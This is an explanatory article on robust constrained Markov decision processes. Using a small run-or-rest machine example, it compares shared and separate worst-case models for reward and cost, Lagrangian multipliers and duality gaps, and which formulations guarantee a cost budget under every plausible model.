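# Shared versus separate adversaries for reward and cost in robust constrained Markov decision processes

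## What is a robust constrained Markov decision process?

A robust constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. The decision-maker has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping an expected cost within a budget, without knowing exactly how the world responds to each action. The model takes its budget from constrained Markov decision processes, an older model that assumes known probabilities, and its uncertain probabilities from robust Markov decision processes, another older model that has no budget. Most of the interest comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy often learns in a simulator and then has to work outside it. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that runs out of battery and crashes because real flight differs from the model it trained on.

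Combining robust and constrained Markov decision processes raises a question that doesn't arise with either alone. We can evaluate reward and cost under the same pessimistic transition probabilities, or we can use two sets, one bad for reward and the other bad for cost.

### A machine that can run or rest

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The example from here on is a small machine with two states, running and resting, that starts out running. While it runs, the operator either carries on or tries to rest it. Carrying on always leaves it running. An attempt to rest it fails with probability p, in which case the machine keeps running. After one step of rest it runs again, whatever the operator does. Each step of running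 earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of wear, and a step at rest earns no reward and causes no wear.

A model P is the full table of next-state probabilities, also called a transition kernel. For the machine, only the failure probability p can vary, so choosing a model means choosing p.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use the whole history. A stationary policy uses only the current state, though it may pick its action at random. The machine's stationary policies differ in only one number that matters, the probability x of trying to rest while the machine runs.

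The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later steps count for less by giving the reward and cost t steps from now a weight of γ^t. We can interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step. The machine's discount factor is 0.5, so the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2.

With r for the reward of a step and c for its cost, the two quantities of interest are the expected discounted totals

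V(π,P) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] and C(π,P) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ],

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and the expectation runs over the histories that π and P produce together. The budget d is the largest value of C allowed. The machine's wear budget is 17/9, or about 1.89. A machine that never rests has a discounted wear of 2, which is 1/9 too much.

Both totals have a simple formula. Write v for the expected discounted reward of a machine that is now running. The present step earns 1. With probability x(1 − p) the next step is a rest, which earns nothing and puts off the next running step until two steps from now, when v has the weight 1/4. Otherwise the machine runs on, and v has the weight 1/2. Hence

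v = 1 + (1 − x(1 − p)) · v/2 + x(1 − p) · v/4,

and solving for v gives

V = C = 4 / (2 + x(1 − p)).

Reward and wear are equal because the machine accumulates both on the same steps. This makes the example extreme but keeps the arithmetic short.

The machine is adapted from a two-state process in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The original process has a second reward for resting, which must reach a set minimum. Since the discounted steps add up to 2, a minimum of 1/9 on rest is the same condition as a maximum of 17/9 on running. The paper's numerical illustration sets the minimum at 1, but no policy can reach that with the paper's probabilities, because even an operator who always tries to rest can be sure of only 2/9. The example here therefore uses a different budget.

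### One known model and a budget

Suppose for the moment that p is known to be 0.5. The problem is then an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, and the standard way to solve it is to stop looking for a policy directly. One looks instead for its occupancy measure μ(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the process is in state s and takes action a. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition that such numbers have to meet. For every state s′,

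Σ_a μ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a),

where p₀ gives the starting probabilities. The discounted time spent in a state has to equal the discounted flow into it. Any non-negative μ that satisfies these equations belongs to some stationary policy, and dividing recovers the policy: π(a|s) is μ(s,a) over the total for state s.

The problem is now linear in μ. Reward is the sum of μ(s,a)r(s,a), cost is the sum of μ(s,a)c(s,a), and the flow conditions are linear equations. The budget just "appends one linear inequality" to a linear programme (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), and there are reliable general methods for solving linear programmes.

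For the machine with p = 0.5, flow balance requires the time at rest to be a quarter of the time spent trying to rest, because half of the attempts succeed and the discount halves that again. The total discounted time is 2, so a wear budget of 17/9 requires at least 1/9 at rest and therefore at least 4/9 on attempts. The best plan spends exactly 4/9 on attempts and the remaining 13/9 carrying on. Dividing 4/9 by the total running time of 17/9 gives x = 4/17. The reward is 17/9.

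The operator has to randomise, because never trying to rest breaks the budget and always trying to rest lowers the reward to 1.6. Unconstrained processes with a known model never require randomising, since they always have an optimal deterministic policy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

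The other route puts a price on the constraint. Choose a multiplier λ ≥ 0, charge it for each unit of cost above the budget, and maximise

V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d)

with no constraint at all. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is r − λc, plus the constant λd. Any policy within the budget has C − d ≤ 0, so the charge can only raise its score, and the maximum over all policies is an upper bound on what the constrained problem can achieve. Each λ gives such a bound. The lowest of them is the dual optimum, and the duality gap is the dual optimum minus the true constrained optimum.

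With p still at 0.5, take λ = 1. Because V = C, the score is 17/9 for every policy, so the bound is 17/9, exactly the optimum that the linear programme found. The gap is zero. (All policies tie at this price, including the one that never rests, so the multiplier confirms the value without picking out the policy.)

The gap is also zero in general, although ordinary convex optimisation does not guarantee this because V is not a concave function of the policy. With p = 0.5, the formula becomes 8/(4 + x). Never trying to rest earns 2, always trying earns 1.6, and trying half of the time earns about 1.78, which is less than 1.8, the average of the first two. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states both the lack of concavity and the zero gap, and occupancy measures explain how both can hold. The average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, because the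 flow conditions are linear. In this example, the average of the occupancy measures for never and always trying to rest belongs to the policy with x = 4/9, which earns exactly 1.8. If every policy is plotted as a point, with its cost on one axis and its reward on the other, the points fill a convex region. One can therefore draw a straight line through the best point within the budget with no point of the region above it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier that closes the gap.

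Altman proved in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that the linear programme and its dual have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning papers usually cite *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) for this result. The short modern proof, found for instance in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), requires finitely many states and actions and a policy that stays strictly inside the budget. It also requires a single, known P, since P appears in the flow conditions.

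### An uncertain model and no budget

Now drop the budget and let p be unknown. Engineers who have watched only a few attempts to rest might conclude no more than that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. That range is the uncertainty set, the set of models regarded as plausible. A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy with the highest reward under the worst model in the set:

max over π of the min over P of V(π,P).

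People often picture the problem as a game in which the decision-maker first commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the worst model for it. The game is only a device for describing the worst case, but the worst-case reward does provide a guarantee. If the uncertainty set comes from data and contains the true model with probability 95%, then the reward actually earned is at least the worst-case reward with at least that probability. Proving this is an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes.

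For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even evaluating a single policy can be computationally intractable. Grand-Clément proves that deciding whether a policy's worst-case reward falls below a given level is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The proof encodes the problem of whether a tour can visit every point of a network exactly once in the adversary's choice of model. This choice is hard because the probabilities in one state may restrict those in another.

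Rectangularity rules this out. An uncertainty set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state, or for each state-action pair, independently of all the others. The machine's set is trivially rectangular because only one state-action pair has an unknown probability. Suppose the machine had a fast and a slow running mode, and the same worn switch, with the same p, controlled resting in both. The set would no longer be rectangular, because the adversary would have to use the same p in both modes, even if it preferred a high p in one and a low p in the other.

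With independent choices the adversary can solve its problem one state at a time, just as a decision-maker does in an ordinary Markov decision process. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that the main results of dynamic programming then carry over. For sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, the central one is the robust Bellman equation

v(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over q of Σ_{s′} q(s′) v(s′) },

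in which q ranges over the plausible next-state probabilities for that pair, and v(s) is the best worst-case reward starting from s. One solves it by value iteration: start from any guess, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Every round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the guesses converge on the only solution.

In the machine example, the equation gives v(rest) = 0.5 · v(run), because a resting machine runs at the next step. It sets v(run) to the larger of 1 + 0.5 · v(run), the value of carrying on, and the value of trying to rest under the worst p. Value iteration from zero gives v(run) = 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. At v(run) = 2, carrying on is worth 2 and trying to rest is worth only 1.625, so without a wear budget the operator should never try to rest the machine, and the uncertainty about p makes no difference.

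Rectangularity by state alone is a weaker assumption, because it lets the adversary link the transition probabilities of different actions in the same state. A similar equation still holds, but a stationary policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the uncertainty set is convex, and that policy may have to randomise. In both cases the final value is the same whether the policy or the model is chosen first. Grand-Clément, like much of the literature, also calls this "strong duality", but it concerns swapping the order in which the policy and the adversary choose, and is unrelated to the multiplier or the duality gap above.

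### Both at once

Neither method works unchanged when the problem has both a budget and an uncertain p. The linear programme needs a single set of flow conditions, but each model has its own. The robust Bellman equation handles many models, but it tracks only one quantity, and the problem now has two, reward and cost.

One could run the robust evaluation twice for a given policy, once for reward and once for cost. The machine shows what comes out. In the formula 4/(2 + x(1 − p)), a larger p makes the denominator smaller and the total larger, for any policy that ever tries to rest. The model that minimises reward is therefore p = 0.25, where

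V = 4 / (2 + 0.75x),

and the model that maximises wear is p = 0.75, where

C = 4 / (2 + 0.25x).

We call p = 0.25 the reward-worst model and p = 0.75 the cost-worst model. When the switch works well, the machine rests a lot and earns less, whereas a switch that sticks keeps it running and increases wear. For an operator who always tries to rest, worst-case reward is 16/11, about 1.45, and worst-case wear is 16/9, about 1.78, even though reward and wear are equal in any one machine, whatever its p.

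Wang and colleagues pointed out that the multiplier method depends on reward minus λ times cost being the value of a single combined reward, which holds under one known model. Two worst-case values may come from different models, so they do not combine in the same way. For the operator who always tries to rest, V − C is zero under every plausible p, but worst-case reward minus worst-case wear is about −0.32. The loss of this property is one reason to doubt that the duality gap remains zero, and Ma and colleagues showed that it can be nonzero.

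So the phrase "robust constrained Markov decision process" leaves room for more than one problem. With separate adversaries, the problem is to

maximise min over P of V(π,P), subject to max over P of C(π,P) ≤ d,

and the two extremes may occur at different models. Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both define it this way. With a shared adversary, some rule picks one model for each policy, and both V and C are judged under it.

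The ambiguity goes back to one of the first papers on the subject. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) defines the two worst cases separately, in the same form as above. In deriving an algorithm, however, it notes that the two kinds of cost "are coupled together in reality", since a deployed system follows a single trajectory. It therefore proposes using one of the two worst-case models for both, chosen according to which cost matters more. A real machine does have only one switch and one p, but the operator does not know which p it is, so a common model can underestimate the wear. If the operator always tries to rest, the calculated wear under the reward-worst model is 16/11, while a machine with the stickiest plausible switch would wear by 16/9.

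## In what ways can the worst-case model be chosen?

Russel and colleagues define the problem with separate worst-case models for reward and cost, but their algorithm uses one model for both. Five formulations cover the main options. In all of them, the decision-maker commits to a policy before the adversary picks a model, and knows what rule the adversary will use. The formulations differ in what the adversary tries to make worse, and in whether the weight on cost is set before or after the policy.

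Write P_V for the reward-worst model of the policy in question and P_C for its cost-worst model. Both can change when the policy changes.

| Formulation | Problem | Order of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adversaries | max over π of min over P of V(π,P), subject to max over P of C(π,P) ≤ d | Policy; then two models, each chosen without regard to the other |
| Shared, reward-worst | max over π of V(π,P_V), subject to C(π,P_V) ≤ d | Policy; then the model that minimises reward |
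| Shared, cost-worst | max over π of V(π,P_C), subject to C(π,P_C) ≤ d | Policy; then the model that maximises cost |
| Shared, penalty-worst | for a fixed λ, max over π of min over P of V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d) | Multiplier; then policy; then model |
| Adversarial multiplier | max over π of min over P and λ ≥ 0 of V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d) | Policy; then model and multiplier together |

The adversary knows the policy, including any probabilities in it, but not how the operator's random choices will turn out. It must use one model for the whole run. Some formulations let it switch to another plausible model at every step, but this doesn't help it against a stationary policy if the uncertainty set is rectangular. In that case, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which it chooses next-state probabilities instead of actions, and such a process always has a stationary optimal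 solution.

### One model for reward and another for cost

With separate adversaries, one sets the machine's p to 0.25 to lower the reward, and the other sets it to 0.75 to increase the wear. The budget then requires

4 / (2 + 0.25x) ≤ 17/9,

so x, the probability of trying to rest, must be at least 8/17, or about 0.47. Further attempts to rest only lower the reward, so the best stationary policy has x = 8/17, with a worst-case reward of 1.7 and a worst-case wear of 17/9. These are two bounds, one on each quantity, and no single machine attains both.

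This seems to be the most common definition in recent work. Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, all use it. Sun, He and colleagues state that they want a policy that satisfies the constraint for every model in the uncertainty set and, among such policies, has the highest worst-case reward. They write the constraint as a minimum on a "utility" rather than a maximum on a cost, so their worst case for the constraint is the model that gives the lowest utility. The two forms are equivalent, just as a minimum on the machine's rest was the same condition as a maximum on its running time.

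The algorithm of Sun and colleagues also uses the two adversaries. It first estimates the reward-worst model for the current policy by repeatedly adjusting the transition probabilities to lower the reward, moving them back into the uncertainty set whenever they leave it. It then searches near the current policy for one that does better under that model. The new policy may break the constraint, so a second step moves it to a nearby policy that meets the constraint under the model with the lowest utility.

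Ganguly (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also evaluates the reward and the constraint each under its worst-case model, and notes that these models may differ. The algorithm doesn't have to combine them because it uses only one at each step. It works on the worst-case constraint value while the policy violates a constraint, and on the worst-case reward once the policy satisfies every constraint.

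*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2025) belongs in the same group. The aim is to minimise a cumulative cost rather than maximise a reward, and the policy must satisfy its constraints in the worst case across a set of environments.

### One model for both

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) gives the clearest statement of a shared adversary. Bossens takes the model that minimises V for the given policy and uses it for both the reward to be maximised and the cost that must stay within the budget. This is the reward-worst formulation. Bossens adds that one can instead use the model that is worst for cost, which gives the cost-worst formulation.

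Under the reward-worst rule, the operator still moves first, and the adversary ignores wear and answers with p = 0.25 for any policy that ever tries to rest. The budget condition becomes 4/(2 + 0.75x) ≤ 17/9, and the smallest x that meets it is 8/51, or about 0.16. The operator tries to rest only a third as often as with separate adversaries, because the formulation measures wear in a machine whose switch works well. The reward at this x is 17/9, or about 1.89. The formulation does not check whether the budget also holds in machines with a worse switch.

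The cost-worst rule gives p = 0.75, so the budget condition is the same as with separate adversaries. The best stationary policy is again x = 8/17. Only the reward value differs: it is 17/9 under the cost-worst rule, which evaluates reward in the same sticky machine, and 1.7 with separate adversaries. In larger problems the two formulations can also select different policies, because the policy with the highest reward under the cost-worst model may not have the highest worst-case reward.

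A shared rule can also leave the problem incompletely defined. Suppose the operator received a fee of 1 per step whether or not the machine ran. Every plausible p would then give the same reward, so every model would be reward-worst, but the wear would still depend on p. Without a further rule to break the tie, C(π,P_V) would have no definite value. Separate adversaries avoid this problem because they use only the lowest reward and the highest cost, regardless of which models produce them.

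Bossens attributes the reward-worst definition to Russel and colleagues. Their defining equation has two separate worst cases, but the attribution fits their algorithm. The algorithm computes worst-case transition probabilities from the main objective alone, draws the next state from them, and records both the objective and the constraint cost along the resulting trajectory. If the recorded constraint cost is over the budget, the multiplier goes up. So the multiplier, whose job is to enforce the budget, reacts to the cost under a model that someone chose for its effect on the objective. The gradient that Russel and colleagues derive for the multiplier a few lines earlier uses the cost-worst model instead. (The pseudocode also takes a minimum where the text, which defines the objective as a cost, takes a maximum. This is probably a slip.)

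For a single state-action pair, Russel and colleagues and Bossens both use an uncertainty set containing all next-state probabilities within a distance α of an estimate, measured as the sum of the absolute differences. The machine's set has this form, with an estimate of p = 0.5 and α = 0.5, since raising p by 0.25 also lowers the chance of a successful rest by 0.25, for a total difference of 0.5. To find the worst model, the adversary sorts the possible next states by their estimated value and moves up to α/2 of probability to the worst state, taking it from the best states first. It has to repeat this as the estimated values change.

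A running machine is worth twice as much as a resting one, so an adversary who wants to lower the reward moves 0.25 of probability from running to resting, and p falls from 0.5 to 0.25. An adversary who wants more wear ranks the same two states by expected wear and moves the probability from resting to running. The reward-worst and cost-worst rules differ only in the values the adversary uses to rank the states.

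### A price on cost that comes first

Bossens objects that Russel and colleagues' algorithm makes either the reward or the cost robust, but not the combined objective that the policy is trained on. Bossens proposes a "Robust Lagrangian", in which the adversary sorts next states by estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, and so looks for the model that is worst for the combined objective. The operator chooses the policy knowing λ, and the adversary then chooses the model knowing both.

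With λ = 0, the penalty-worst model is the reward-worst model, and with a very large λ it approaches the cost-worst one. For values of λ in between, it can be neither. Suppose a policy has three plausible models, with a reward and cost of 1 and 1 in the first, 3 and 3 in the second, and 1.5 and 2 in the third. The first is worst for reward and the second is worst for cost. But at λ = 1, reward minus cost is zero in both of them and −0.5 in the third, so the adversary picks the third.

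The machine has no such intermediate case. Since V = C, the score is

(1 − λ) · 4 / (2 + x(1 − p)) + λ · 17/9.

When λ is below 1, the adversary sets p = 0.25 to make the machine run less, and when λ is above 1, it sets p = 0.75 to make the machine run more. The operator's best policy also jumps at λ = 1. The best stationary policy never tries to rest at λ = 0.5 and always tries to at λ = 2. A fixed λ therefore does not determine how to keep to the budget, so an algorithm has to adjust it. Bossens raises λ when the cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d.

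The penalty-worst model is attractive because reward and cost again combine into the single reward r − λc, as in the ordinary multiplier method. Bossens uses this to show that a standard policy gradient method works for the combined objective. Such a method samples runs and shifts the policy towards actions that led to high scores. The proof holds for any fixed model, including the penalty-worst one.

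Bossens then trains the adversary as a second policy with its own gradient. This policy observes a state and an action and chooses the next state. It learns to make next states with a high combined score less likely, and is penalized for leaving the uncertainty set. It starts from the estimated model and becomes harsher during training. Bossens makes the change gradual because a policy that faces the worst case immediately may never learn what usually happens, and because one badly estimated state can make a sorting adversary send every state-action pair there, which abruptly changes the whole model.

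Sun and colleagues raise a different objection to Russel and colleagues' method. The worst-case model depends on the policy, and an update that does not account for this may not follow the true gradient, so it can fail to improve the policy. The objection is weaker against a penalty-worst model than against a reward-worst one. A penalty-worst model minimises the penalised score, which the operator is trying to raise. If it is the only minimiser, the shift in the model caused by a small change of policy has no first-order effect on that score. A reward-worst model minimises the reward but not the penalised score, so its shift with the policy can change the cost at first order, and the update omits this effect.

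### Letting the adversary set the price

In the last formulation, the operator no longer knows the multiplier λ when committing to a policy. The adversary then picks the model and λ together, with no upper limit on λ.

Suppose first that some plausible model puts the policy over budget. The adversary picks that model and makes λ as large as it likes, so the score has no lower limit. Now suppose that the policy stays within the budget under every plausible model. Then C − d is never positive, any λ above zero can only raise the score, and the adversary does best with λ = 0 and the reward-worst model. Hence

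min over P and λ ≥ 0 of [V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d)] = min over P of V(π,P) if max over P of C(π,P) ≤ d, and −∞ otherwise.

If at least one policy can meet the budget, an operator who wants to avoid −∞ faces exactly the same problem as with separate adversaries. For the machine, the answer is again x = 8/17 and a reward of 1.7. The adversary chooses only one model for each policy, but it doesn't need separate models for cost and reward. If some model breaks the budget, choosing it already gives −∞, and otherwise the adversary can choose the model with the lowest reward.

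This works only because λ is unbounded. If the adversary could not raise λ above 2, the operator's best stationary policy would be to try to rest about 24% of the time and accept the risk of a penalty. A higher limit moves the figure closer to 8/17, or about 47%, but in this example no finite limit reaches it, because the operator always gains a little by going slightly over the budget in the worst case.

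A training algorithm cannot use an infinite multiplier, so it typically holds λ at some finite value, improves the policy, searches for the model that minimises the score at that λ, adjusts λ and repeats. It is therefore searching for a penalty-worst model each time, even if the problem was written with an adversarial multiplier. The two formulations contain the same expression and differ only in whether λ is set before or after the policy. That order can change the optimal value, and the difference is the duality gap.

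### Why authors choose differently

If the constraint has to hold whatever the true model is, it must be checked against the model that is worst for cost. There is no reason to expect that model to be worst for reward as well, which is the argument for using separate adversaries. A drone might lose the most reward if wind delays its deliveries, and incur the most cost if its battery drains fast. The designer does not know in advance which mismatch will occur.

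Russel and colleagues' point about the single trajectory does not contradict this, because two bounds can both be correct even if no single system attains both.

Sharing one adversary also has a practical advantage. A simulator runs one model at a time, and each run yields both a reward and a cost under that model. Separate adversaries require simulating every policy under two models, and the two sets of runs may visit quite different states. Training then takes more computation, but it is still possible. Before they merge the two models, Russel and colleagues write the policy update as a sum of two parts, one for the objective under its own worst model and one for the constraint cost under another. Each part could be estimated from its own runs.

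Bossens describes an earlier objective, R3C, that does something similar with several simulators that have different parameters. It runs each simulator for one step from the current state, then combines the worst value with the worst constraint cost. It can handle large control problems because it doesn't need explicit transition probabilities. However, the number of simulators has to stay small, and with four, for example, the worst case is only the worst of those four models.

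## Which choices guarantee the constraint for every plausible model?

Written out in full, the claim "the constraint holds for every plausible model" means that the operator fixes one policy π in advance, and then

C(π,P) ≤ d for every P in the uncertainty set.

The policy can react to what happens during a run, because it may use the whole history, but the operator cannot swap it for another one after finding out which model is true. (A policy drawn at random at the start also counts as one policy, provided that C averages over the draw.)

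Ensuring that every plausible model has some policy within the budget is much easier than finding one policy that stays within the budget in every model. Suppose the machine had two buttons, one that always rests it and one that does nothing, and the operator did not know which was which. Let the wear budget be 1.4. In either model, always pressing the working button gives an expected wear of 4/3, so each model has a safe policy, but no single policy is safe in both. In at least one of the two models, the operator's first choice is wrong with probability at least one half, and a wrong first choice raises the expected wear to at least 5/3. The worst-case expected wear is therefore at least 1.5, which is over the budget even if the operator learns from the first mistake.

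The claim contains one condition for each plausible model, and there may be infinitely many. They reduce to a single condition:

max over P of C(π,P) ≤ d.

If every plausible model keeps the cost at or below d, then so does the model with the highest cost. Conversely, no plausible model costs more than the highest one, so if that one is within the budget, they all are. (With finitely many states and actions, a highest cost exists as long as the uncertainty set includes its own boundary. Otherwise the least upper bound takes its place, and the argument is the same.)

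The reward V does not appear in this condition, so only the cost adversary matters for safety. The reward model we choose affects which safe policy looks best and how much reward we can guarantee.

### Testing the formulations

With separate adversaries, the constraint is the condition above, so any policy that satisfies it is safe. The cost-worst formulation gives the same guarantee, because P_C is by definition a model with the highest cost. If several models tie for the highest cost, the choice among them can affect only the reward.

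The adversarial multiplier guarantees the constraint for every plausible model as long as at least one safe policy exists. Any policy that goes over budget in some plausible model scores −∞, so a policy with a finite score is safe. If no safe policy exists, every policy scores −∞ and all of them are trivially optimal.

The reward-worst formulation can fail because it requires only C(π,P_V) ≤ d, which is one of the conditions in the claim and not necessarily the hardest to meet. The table shows the results for the machine, whose budget is 17/9, or about 1.89. The last row gives the solution to the ordinary constrained problem at p = 0.5, with no allowance for uncertainty.

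| Formulation | Probability x of trying to rest | Reported reward | Guaranteed reward | Reported wear | True worst-case wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversaries | 8/17 ≈ 0.47 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Shared, reward-worst | 8/51 ≈ 0.16 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.96 |
| Shared, cost-worst | 8/17 ≈ 0.47 | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| One model, p = 0.5 | 4/17 ≈ 0.24 | 1.89 | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.94 |

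The reward-worst policy reports wear of 17/9, exactly on budget. In the stickiest plausible machine, its wear is

4 / (2 + 0.25 · 8/51) = 51/26 ≈ 1.96.

A machine that never rests wears by 2, so this policy removes only about a third of the excess. A stationary policy is within budget only if x(1 − p) is at least 2/17. With x = 8/51, that requires p to be at most 0.25, so the policy exceeds the budget on every plausible machine except the one with p = 0.25.

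The model with the lowest output also has the least wear, so the reward-worst rule checks safety in the safest plausible model. Here the rule is less safe than ignoring the uncertainty, because an operator who assumed p = 0.5 would rest the machine more often.

The reward-worst rule is safe in some other problems. Suppose the budget limited downtime instead of wear, with a cost of 1 for each step at rest. Downtime and running time always add up to 2, so the model with the lowest reward would also have the highest cost, and the rule would check the right model. The rule is safe if whatever lowers the reward also raises the cost, but anyone using it has to show that this holds for their problem.

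The reward-worst algorithm does not provide the guarantee promised in the papers that introduced it. In 2020, Russel and colleagues wrote that the worst-case cumulative constraint cost of a deployed system would not exceed the safety budget. In the follow-up *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs*, Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2021) describe the aim as satisfying the constraints "in all possible situations". In both papers, the definition supports this promise, but the algorithm does not, because it uses only the reward-worst model.

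The follow-up also mentions using whichever of the two worst-case models satisfies the constraint and gives the higher objective value as the common model. This is no safer, because it only requires the constraint to hold under at least one of the two models, not every plausible model. With x = 8/51, the machine meets its budget under the reward-worst model but exceeds it under the cost-worst one, so the rule would select the reward-worst model and accept the policy.

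The cost-worst formulation has a milder problem. Its safety claim is correct, but its reported reward of 17/9 is not guaranteed, because a machine with a better switch can earn as little as 1.7.

Safety depends only on the worst-case cost, so one can check a policy after training, whichever formulation produced it. The check needs that cost or an upper bound on it, and a search that stops at a fairly bad model gives only a lower bound. For a stationary policy and a rectangular uncertainty set, one can get an upper bound by repeatedly applying the robust Bellman equation for cost, starting from the highest conceivable cost (2 for the machine). Every round gives a valid upper bound, so it is safe to stop at any point.

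### How far can a fixed multiplier overrun the budget?

A fixed multiplier λ puts a finite price on going over budget, and a policy may find the price worth paying. At λ = 0.5, the operator's best policy is never to rest the machine, which overruns the budget by 1/9. The formulation still gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose that a policy scores at least v under every plausible model:

V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d) ≥ v.

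Rearranging gives λ(C(π,P) − d) ≤ V(π,P) − v. Let V_max be the largest discounted reward that any policy can earn under any plausible model. Then, for λ > 0,

C(π,P) − d ≤ (V_max − v) / λ for every plausible P.

For the machine, V_max is 2. At λ = 0.5, the policy that never rests scores 2 − 0.5 · 1/9, or about 1.94, so the bound on its overrun is 1/9, which is exact in this case. At λ = 2, the best stationary policy always tries to rest. Its worst-case score is 2, so the bound is zero and the policy is safe. However, this policy guarantees a reward of only 1.45, compared with 1.7 for the best safe stationary policy. The score adds λ for each unit of unused budget and subtracts λ for each unit of overrun, so a high λ favors policies that avoid wear even when the budget allows it.

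Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, avoid this by charging only for overruns. They give no credit for unused budget and fix λ at a high value. In the terms used here, the score becomes

V(π,P) − λ · max(0, C(π,P) − d).

This is the adversarial multiplier with a cap. An adversary who chooses a multiplier from 0 to λ after seeing the policy picks 0 if the policy is within budget and λ if it is over. The same rearrangement gives the same bound on the overrun. We can also find a value for v before training. A safe policy incurs no penalty, so its score is its worst-case reward, and the best policy must score at least as much. The machine has a safe policy with a guaranteed reward of 1.7, so the best policy can overrun by at most 0.3/λ. With λ = 30, this bound is 0.01, and the best stationary policy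 overruns by about 0.006.

Ganguly and colleagues' own theorem covers learning over many episodes, with an adversary that picks disturbances at each step instead of a transition model. They let λ grow with the number of episodes and prove, under conditions on how hard the system is to learn, that the average violation per episode tends to zero. They measure violation under the disturbances the algorithm selected in each episode. The algorithm selects these to lower the penalised reward, so they may not be the worst ones for the constraint, and the theorem is therefore weaker than the claim about every plausible model.

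Ganguly proves a similar bound for a different objective, in which everything is a cost. The policy minimises the larger of its worst-case main cost divided by λ and its largest worst-case overrun on any constraint. If each step costs at most 1, the total cost is at most H = 1/(1 − γ), so a safe policy scores at most H/λ. The best policy scores no more than that, so its overrun is also at most H/λ. Ganguly states the result as an overrun of at most ε when λ = 2H/ε.

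A margin can remove the remaining overrun. Ganguly assumes that the optimal policy stays within every limit by a known amount ξ, even in the worst case, and tightens the limits by ξ during training. The machine doesn't satisfy this assumption, since its best policy uses the whole budget, but a margin still works here, although it lowers the reward. If we lower the wear budget by 0.01, penalize only overruns and set λ to 33, the bound limits the overrun to just under 0.01. The resulting policy therefore stays within the original budget and still guarantees a reward of at least 1.67.

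### A model that changes during a run

So far, "every plausible model" has meant every model that stays fixed over time. A switch may also deteriorate during use, so that p is 0.3 at first and 0.6 later. With a rectangular uncertainty set, such changes cannot worsen a stationary policy's worst case, so an operator who tries to rest with probability 8/17 still stays within the expected wear budget.

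A policy that uses the history can be safe under every fixed model but unsafe under a changing one. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) construct such a policy in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*. The constraint requires an expected utility of at least 0.5. The policy goes left or right with equal probability, and going right immediately earns a utility of 0.5. Both routes lead to the same state, from which the process moves to X with an unknown probability p and to Y otherwise. In the last step, the policy can collect either another 0.5 of utility or some reward. It collects the utility only at X if it went left, and only at Y if it went right.

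With a fixed p, the expected utility is p/2 on the left route and 0.5 + (1 − p)/2 on the right route. The average of the two is 0.5 for every p, because any change in p lowers one route's utility by as much as it raises the other's. If an adversary can instead choose p between 0.25 and 0.75 after seeing which route the policy took, it chooses 0.25 after left and 0.75 after right, and the average falls to 0.375.

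Ganguly and Ghosh therefore argue that the problem definition has to specify the kind of adversary. They use one that can change the model at each step. This gives the stronger guarantee because such an adversary can also keep the model fixed, so a policy that is safe against it is safe under every fixed model in the set.

### The true model may lie outside the set

The claim covers only the models in the uncertainty set, so it is only as good as the set. Bossens chooses the allowed distance α from the estimated probabilities so that the set contains the true model with a known probability. For each state-action pair, the distance is

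α = √( (2/n) · ln(2^S · S · A / δ) )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and n the number of times that the pair appears in the data. For each pair, the true probabilities lie outside this range with a probability of at most δ/(SA). Adding these up over all SA pairs gives at most δ, so the whole set contains the true model with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Whenever it does, a policy that meets the constraint for every model in the set also meets it in reality. The operator can even use the same data to choose the policy, because the set covers the true model or fails to cover it regardless of which policy comes out.

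The machine has two states and two actions, so S and A are both 2. The range from 0.25 to 0.75 corresponds to α = 0.5, and with δ = 0.05 the formula requires 47 observed attempts to rest. Narrowing the range to 0.45–0.55 would require 1,154 attempts. These numbers are higher than necessary because the formula treats all four state-action pairs as unknown, although only one is.

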